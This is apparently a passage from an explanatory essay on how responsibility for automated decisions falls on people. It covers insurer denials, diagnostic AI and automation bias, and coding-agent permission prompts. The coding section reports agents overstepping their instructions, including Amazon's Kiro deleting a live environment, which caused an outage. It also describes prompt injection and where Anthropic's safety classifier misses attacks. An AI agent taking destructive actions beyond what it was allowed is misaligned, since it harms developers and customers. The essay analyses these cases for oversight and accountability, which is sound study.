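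None of these laws sets a minimum time a doctor must spend on a denial. Insurers face deadlines for deciding, which protect patients from delay but also put pressure on reviewers. A regulator could check whether doctors are actually reviewing denials by comparing the number each doctor signs with the hours that doctor works. At five minutes each, reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken about 78 doctors working full-time for two months.

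The inspector general recommended that Medicare's regulator, CMS, regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them. This data would show where reversals are concentrated, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had read the file.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that Medicare is testing AI for prior authorisation in its traditional programme, which rarely required it before. A licensed clinician must sign off on each refusal. But the technology companies that run the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have much the same incentive as insurers to make those clinicians work quickly.

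### Who was exposed?

The doctors who signed are not named as defendants in either case. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna names two Cigna companies and 50 unidentified "Does", placeholders for people or firms that the plaintiffs may add later. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare, naviHealth and 50 Does.

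So the signature helped Cigna comply with insurance rules far more than it moved liability. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx said that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved it. This suggests that Cigna worried about whether the process was legal and used a doctor's signature partly to address that worry.

The doctors carried some risk. Van Terheyden's denial letter had a doctor's name on it, and ProPublica published the names and totals of three medical directors. A doctor can also lose a licence. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve an operation. But the doctors are at most a minor moral crumple zone, because the press and the plaintiffs targeted the companies.

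The software's maker, naviHealth, is a defendant only in the case against UnitedHealth, which owns it. Humana used naviHealth's tool as an outside customer and faces its own class action. The nursing-home association LeadingAge notes in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that CMS holds Medicare Advantage insurers responsible for their contractors' compliance with its rules. An insurer therefore keeps its duties to the regulator even when it buys the software from another company.

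For now, patients bear most of the cost of wrong denials. If only 5% of patients appeal, as Cigna expected, the insurer keeps what it saved on the other 95% even if every appeal succeeds. The doctor's signature also helps the insurer, because a letter in which a doctor calls a test unnecessary probably discourages more people from appealing than a notice that two codes didn't match.

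## Doctors using diagnostic AI

A doctor who uses diagnostic AI is responsible for the patient's care, can examine the patient or the scan, and can order another test, whereas the insurers' medical directors signed denials for patients they had never met. The doctor is also the easiest person to sue if the diagnosis is wrong.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and they may be liable for a late diagnosis if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

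### A recommendation the doctor can't inspect

Lawton and colleagues begin their liability-sink argument with a doctor who can't see how the software arrived at its recommendation, and so can't tell whether it detected something the doctor missed or made a mistake. If the doctor makes a diagnosis first and then compares it with the software's, this helps only when the two agree. When they differ, the doctor must either trust the software as they would a knowledgeable colleague or ignore it. The doctor is legally answerable either way, and may be unable to recover any of the damages from the software's maker.

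Doctors have long relied on tools whose workings they can't see, such as machines that interpret heart traces. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) argue that decision-support software is different because it combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and produces a recommendation that a doctor could follow without further thought. An X-ray, by comparison, records the state of the patient and leaves the reasoning to the doctor.

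In England the hospital usually pays the damages, but a finding of fault can still harm the doctor. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Some recover partly by learning from what went wrong, which is hard when nobody can explain the software's mistake. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to avoid the risk by switching the software off. If the software is good, patients would then lose its benefits.

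### When is a doctor negligent?

Under the English *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to diagnostic software. She argues that doctors have no general duty to follow a system just because it outperforms the average doctor, since it may not outperform this doctor on this patient. In her view a duty can arise only if three conditions hold:

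- It is lawful and clinically appropriate to use the system for this patient.
- A body such as NICE, which issues national clinical guidance, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced this recommendation.

A doctor who rejects an endorsed system's recommendation needs a reason beyond unease, for example that the patient differs from those the system was designed for. Following the recommendation is normally reasonable, unless the doctor ignored contrary symptoms or used the system outside its intended scope.

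No court has to adopt Berz's scheme, but it fits the existing tests well, and under it doctors seem less likely to be held liable than Lawton and colleagues suggest. If an endorsed system misses a tumour and nothing else pointed to one, the doctor has probably not been negligent. The patient might then have nobody to hold liable and would bear the loss alone.

In malpractice cases, American courts also compare the doctor's conduct with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. The main difference is that in the United States a lay jury usually chooses between experts hired by the two sides, while in England a judge hears the case without a jury.

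English and Scottish patients are entitled to know about material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz argues that if a system is known to be less reliable for a particular group, a doctor may have to tell patients in that group about this. The doctor can do so only if the maker or the hospital has passed the information on.

### What the maker owes

Most American states follow the *learned-intermediary rule*, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally meets its duty to warn by giving an adequate warning to the doctor rather than the patient. The rationale is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk.

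If courts apply the rule to diagnostic AI, it could easily produce a liability sink. Suppose a maker tells hospitals that its software is less accurate on patients with dense breast tissue. The maker has then probably met its duty to warn, and a doctor who relies on the software for such a patient looks careless. But the rule does not protect a maker whose warning was inadequate, and it does not normally defeat a claim that the design was defective. A general warning that the software can make mistakes gives the doctor little help in deciding which results to doubt.

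English law has no separate rule of this name, though a judge may consider what the maker told doctors when deciding whether a product was defective. The doubt over whether software counts as a product is a bigger obstacle for an English patient.

Makers can also use disclaimers to shift liability to the hospitals and doctors who use their software. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the health-law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to negotiate over these terms. She thinks hospitals are in a strong position because many vendors want to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. Small clinics presumably have less bargaining power than large hospital groups.

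Mello also suggests that a poor system which nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque system caused the harm. By contrast, tools that involve a person may be more likely to make hospitals and clinicians liable, because the error may arise from how the person used the tool. (American device law gives makers a reason to explain their software, since it exempts some decision-support tools whose advice a doctor can independently review.)

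Berz argues that English judges can partly correct for opacity by drawing conclusions from missing records. In *Keefe* (2010), the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required. A hospital that failed to keep a record of the software's output might face similar treatment. But in *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the court refused to draw such a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

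Very few courts have decided a negligence claim over medical AI. In September 2026, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues gave the shortage of real cases as one reason for using an experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Most American malpractice claims settle privately, so even a growing number of disputes might leave little public record.

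Older cases show that the law can reach beyond the individual doctor. The named defendants in *Bolam*, *Bolitho* and *Montgomery*, the 2015 case on material risks, were health authorities or hospital committees rather than doctors. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to train staff to use new software. Makers can face claims too, as patients' lawsuits over the Therac-25 and the Florida verdict against Tesla show. However, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2020 that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. There are too few judgments to confirm or refute the liability sink, so it remains a well-argued prediction.

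### How often do doctors follow wrong advice?

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. The radiologists did far worse on those:

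| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the very experienced radiologists got five or six of the 12 misleading cases right, and the inexperienced ones got two or three.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the experiment used a simulated AI with a preset error rate. Users would soon stop trusting a real tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, but they might become less watchful with one that is rarely wrong. The table also compares results after wrong suggestions with results after right ones, not with unaided reading. Right suggestions probably helped, so part of the gap reflects their benefit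 rather than harm from the wrong ones.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 (about 22%) and gave the same wrong answer as the model in 93.

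The 93 errors are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one. Across the whole trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with AI and 32 went from right to wrong, so patients would have gained overall.

Pathologists working alone were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, because they were wrong in the other 81. In 12 of those 39, or at least 31%, they gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one, though some of these changes may be the normal variation between two readings of the same case. In this trial, the pathologists were poor at catching the model's errors, partly because they and the model were often wrong on the same cases.

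Doctors can also be misled by an AI when they form their own opinion first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI in moving their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. They were right to switch in 29 of these and wrong in 38. The wrong switches made up about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was often right, so the share of its wrong suggestions that misled them must be higher. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

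Experience made more of a difference in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such ratings, too few to prove that experts are immune to AI errors, and such errors clearly did affect the experts in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

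Part of the problem may be that bad advice misleads doctors whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

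Doctors may be more sceptical of software than of each other. In many breast-screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who came after an AI with those who came after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

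*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds, and also found strong scepticism. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Few thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Doctors may not act the way they report, but if they believe a tool only when it agrees with them, it cannot correct many of their mistakes.

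### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist who missed something that an AI system had found. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public took part. In the two hypothetical lawsuits, the radiologist missed either a brain bleed in a stroke patient or a chest abnormality in a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

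The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. In the brain-bleed case, this had a large effect:

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed every time, but the share of people who sided against the radiologist was almost 20 percentage points higher when an AI system had found it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, which would explain why they were more lenient when told about its errors.

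Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a similar brain-bleed case. Because the bleed was missed, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag.

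Tacconelli and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in an experiment on treatment decisions, which repeated a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They described a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

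American participants rated the same treatment 0.42 points more reasonable, on average, when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. The standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it, while the non-standard dose scored 5.16 and 4.74. German hospital doctors, whose profession supplies the experts German courts rely on, also rated rejecting a standard recommendation lower than accepting it (5.31 compared with 6.03).

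All these averages are above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally condemn doctors who disagreed with the AI. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it about the same. Doctors therefore risk the harshest judgment when they reject both the AI and standard practice.

None of these experiments shows what a real jury would do, because participants read a short description and didn't hear competing experts or deliberate together. But doctors and their insurers can read the results, and fear of a verdict may affect doctors whether or not it is accurate.

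Suppose 20 patients have nodules like the one in the thyroid example, and one of the patients has cancer. If a doctor follows the AI and orders 20 biopsies, 19 people have an unnecessary procedure, but few of them are likely to sue. Overriding all 20 flags spares those 19 people but misses the cancer, and the record shows that the software flagged it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

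Liability pressures doctors to confirm the software's positive results, including false alarms, which lead to extra tests and anxiety for patients. It gives doctors no reason to stay silent about something suspicious that the software did not flag. Liability could therefore make doctors worse at rejecting false alarms without making them miss more disease. When the software overlooks something, automation bias is the greater danger.

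### When the doctor's responsibility is fair

Berz defends keeping the doctor legally accountable. Doctors know things about a patient that no data set contains, can discuss the patient's wishes, and have the authority to disregard the software. She thinks patients are entitled to a decision that somebody can justify in terms they understand. Doctors can also reasonably answer for a diagnosis they help improve, and Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes.

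The lung-pathology trial weakens that last argument, because the people and the model often made the same mistakes. But the case for holding doctors accountable doesn't depend on their catching every error. It is fair to blame a doctor who ignores symptoms that plainly contradict the software's result.

Doctors clearly meet one of the four conditions for a real review, which is the authority to refuse. They usually have good information about the patient but not about the software. The juror experiments suggest that they may be penalized for refusing, by the law rather than by an employer.

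Whether doctors have enough time to check the AI's output depends mostly on the hospital. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys accurate software, has its doctors only check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker than diagnosing. The doctors soon approve nearly everything. If a doctor then misses an error, much of the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

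Nicholson Price, a law professor interviewed by Michigan Law, says many doctors have had no training in spotting algorithmic errors. He wants hospitals to specify the role of the doctor reviewing the AI's output, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from verifying it. He also points out that a suitable doctor may not be available. A tool that could bring eye care to places without an ophthalmologist loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every result.

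### Who else could pay, and what the doctor could see instead

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI system's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

Product liability would move the cost furthest from the doctor. Lawton and colleagues want British law to cover software sold without hardware and to make it easier to prove that a faulty system caused the harm. The EU has since revised its product liability rules to cover software that reaches the market from December 2026. A patient would still have to show that the system was defective, and one wrong result wouldn't prove that, because even a good system makes some errors.

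Another option is to treat the software like an employee on the clinical team and hold the hospital or the maker liable for its mistakes. A court would then have to decide how good the software must be. Lawton and colleagues note that a maker could hardly ask for a lower standard than a competent clinician's, because that would mean admitting its product was worse than a doctor. *Enterprise liability* would go further and make the hospital liable for harm from the care it organises, even if no individual was found liable. This suits errors caused by workload or poor procurement, which hospitals control and doctors don't.

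Makers and clinicians could also share the cost through insurance. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal for a common pool, with contributions based on measured risk. Charging makers more when their error rates are high would give them a reason to improve, which a flat contribution would not. Berz suggests that legislators consider dividing liability in proportion to each party's role, or compensating patients without proof of fault in areas where nobody can trace the cause. A no-fault scheme would help patients whose doctors reasonably followed a faulty system, but it would need another way to press makers to improve.

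Changing who pays would not improve the doctor's check. Lawton and colleagues propose improving it by having the software stop recommending treatments. In their diabetes example, it would instead predict how each treatment might affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and the doctor and patient would choose between them. Lawton and colleagues think doctors would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they actually made. This is plausible, but predictions can also mislead, and the paper reports no trial of the design.

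Adding explanations is not a reliable fix. Giorgetti and colleagues report that doctors can't always use them effectively and may remain biased after seeing them. The software could instead withhold its prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, possibly because doctors take the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

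Hospitals could adopt the two-read routine from the juror experiment without any change in the law. The doctor reads the scan and records an opinion before seeing the AI's result. This preserves an independent judgement and leaves a record for measuring how often the AI changes a doctor's mind for better or worse. However, it takes more of the doctor's time, and many hospitals buy the software to save that time.

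## Coding agents: permission prompts and the Amazon outage

A *coding agent* is a program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's behalf. A doctor who uses diagnostic AI makes one diagnosis at a time, but a developer with a coding agent may have to approve or refuse dozens or hundreds of commands a day, nearly all of them harmless. Approval rates are easier to find here than in medicine or insurance because the agent's maker can count the approvals and refusals, and a catch rate has also been measured.

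Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code. It published them while replacing most of its permission prompts with automatic review, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly.

### When the agent asks

A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results until the task seems finished. Somebody can review the edited code afterwards, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

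In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely, but it stops to show the developer each file edit or shell command (an instruction to the operating system) before carrying it out. The developer can allow it, refuse it, or set a rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt. Developers can also turn the prompts off with an option that Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions".

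Many dangerous requests come from an agent going further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) and tried to delete branches from the shared server. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it picked the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Commands like these look routine unless the developer remembers exactly what they asked for. An attacker can also hijack an agent through *prompt injection*, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

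### How often developers approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain the rise, which could reflect a stronger habit of approving, safer requests or a different mix of users.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether users are catching the dangerous commands. Anthropic suspects that many users approve reflexively, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. A developer may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, which weakens the comparison. But it does show that users are willing to say no when they have something readable to disagree with.

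Many developers avoid some of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which can do almost anything a shell command can. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. The approval rate excludes every command that ran without a prompt.

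### A dangerous command among safe ones

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the commands through its *classifier*, the software that decides in place of the user in its new "auto mode".

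Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and the classifier's was 89%. Using both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier because they refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The 5% figure is imprecise because it is based on only six refusals.

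Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. They could refuse with a click, and the text in front of them showed the danger. They seem to have lacked attention more than information or authority, like the drivers who had a clear view of the road.

Approval fatigue may explain that decline, but so may differences between testers, because each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who had reached 50 prompts by the time it appeared may have clicked fastest from the start. With only one planted command per tester, the test also can't show whether one tester in seven always reads carefully or every tester reads carefully one time in seven. This matters because in the first case a firm could choose better reviewers.

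The test has other weaknesses. Anthropic designed it and was selling the alternative. It reports that users who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more *pull requests* (proposed code changes) for their teams, so reducing interruptions has commercial value. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have harmed them. A developer with years of work on the same machine would probably be more careful.

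Other features of the test could have raised the testers' score. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a real mistake often looks like sensible problem-solving. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out. Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier did in this test.

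### What developers say they do

In an independent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

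Nearly half of respondents said they read carefully, but testers caught only one in seven dangerous commands. Either the two groups differ a good deal or people overestimate their own care. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the third who admitted being less careful is an underestimate.

In the same survey, 77% of developers said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it won't catch a harmful command that looks routine.

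Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did this, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. Many people who checked the finished code were therefore still approving the commands that produced it without close review. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions this way.

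Knowing about the dangers didn't make developers more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

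Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve dangerous or sensitive actions without looking. The survey can't establish that inspecting diffs made them more careful, but a diff gives an approver something concrete to check.

The surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they don't measure how often people catch bad actions. An experiment by Yan comes closer to measuring this. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions in one of three ways: approving each action, leaving the review to an AI model, or writing their own rules in advance. The user-written rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Many had set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until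 the agent prompted them, and they then usually approved the action.

### Automatic review

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and small-team plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by a script still began in manual mode, as did sessions in a configuration for customers who handle American health data.

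The classifier is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those can't sway it towards approval. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a command, a slower second stage reasons about the command before deciding. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent normally looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

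Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by agents that its own staff were using. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases).

In most of its misses, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Comparing the 17% with the testers' results also doesn't show that the classifier beats people on real cases. Anthropic had collected cases that an employee had refused at the time or that someone flagged later, so people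 had already caught some of them.

Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The comparison is observational because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments when the mode launched, so cautious users may have kept their riskiest work under manual approval. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial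 reasons, their share of serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

Two outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. For the latest Claude models, the classifier could add little protection in this test, because an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded without it, when permissions were bypassed. The comparable automatic review in OpenAI's Codex let through 5.83%, though OpenAI has since updated it.

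### Sandboxing

A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment where an agent can run commands without access to the rest of the computer or the network. A command that would otherwise wipe a developer's files can destroy only what is in the sandbox. This bounded design works even if neither a person nor a classifier recognises the danger.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, an agent needs an exception to download a software library, and each exception gives a harmful command another way out of the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours or how much money this work takes, so readers can't tell from its account when a sandbox is worth the effort and expense. A company that runs the same kind of task every day can reuse its configuration,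 but a freelancer who switches projects each week may have to keep changing it.

Developers seem more willing to give agents autonomy when the agents are limited in what they can do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, developers wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the answers. About half of the respondents already restricted what their agents could access, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

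Auto mode uses some of these ideas. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check, because the developer can undo the changes using the project's version history. It also suspends users' broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. This is a weaker limit than a sandbox without a network connection, because the classifier has to detect that a command would send secrets out.

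### Who answers for an approved command?

Auto mode moves most decisions from the user to Anthropic's classifier, but under Anthropic's consumer terms the user is still responsible for "all Actions", which include changes to software that Claude makes on the user's behalf. The terms don't distinguish between actions the user approved and actions the classifier allowed. They cover Claude Code on the free and individual paid plans. Anthropic has separate commercial terms for teams, larger companies and developers who connect to its models directly.

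The consumer terms also warn that actions may contain errors and tell users not to rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy". That instruction is hard to reconcile with a product that lets people stop checking each action. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, reproduces the passage.

Suppose a freelance developer on an individual plan runs Claude Code in auto mode, and it deletes a client's database. The client would probably claim against the developer, who never saw the command. The developer could try to recover the money from Anthropic, but would first have to overcome these terms. The developer would therefore be a likely liability sink despite having approved nothing. If the developer were an employee, the employer would normally pay.

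A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a consumer, but the terms still affect Anthropic's incentives. If its protection had depended on users approving each action, Anthropic would have had a legal reason to keep prompting them. Since users on these plans accept responsibility for all actions anyway, it could drop most of the prompts without taking on liability for the classifier's mistakes.

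### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Customers use it to track their AWS spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had been involved. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a full account of that report.

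Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make some changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the system it was working on. Rebuilding from scratch can be a sensible fix on a test system, but customers were using this one.

Two approval steps should have applied to the deletion. Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and according to the Financial Times, a change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes the normal rule as approval by two people. But the engineer had what Amazon called "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so the agent had the same permissions and nobody else had to approve the deletion.

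The published accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved Kiro's action when asked or had let it run without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both of the outages they knew of, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which points towards the second explanation. If that is right, the problem was less that a person approved the action without properly checking it than that someone had let the agent act without approval.

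### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In a public statement, Amazon described the error as "misconfigured access controls". It said the event was extremely limited and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

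Amazon has a point about access. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, and narrower permissions would have stopped both the person and Kiro. But that doesn't make Kiro's part a coincidence, because the agent's choice also contributed to the outage. According to the Financial Times, the engineer had asked for some changes, and Kiro chose to make them by deleting the environment.

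"User error" is also an odd name for a misconfigured permission. Engineers at large companies often don't set their own permissions, and Amazon hasn't said who got these wrong. If the mistake was an administrator's or came from a faulty default, calling it user error blames the person who was using the tool. Even if the engineer set the permissions, letting an agent inherit all of its operator's permissions is a company design decision that the engineer probably had no part in.

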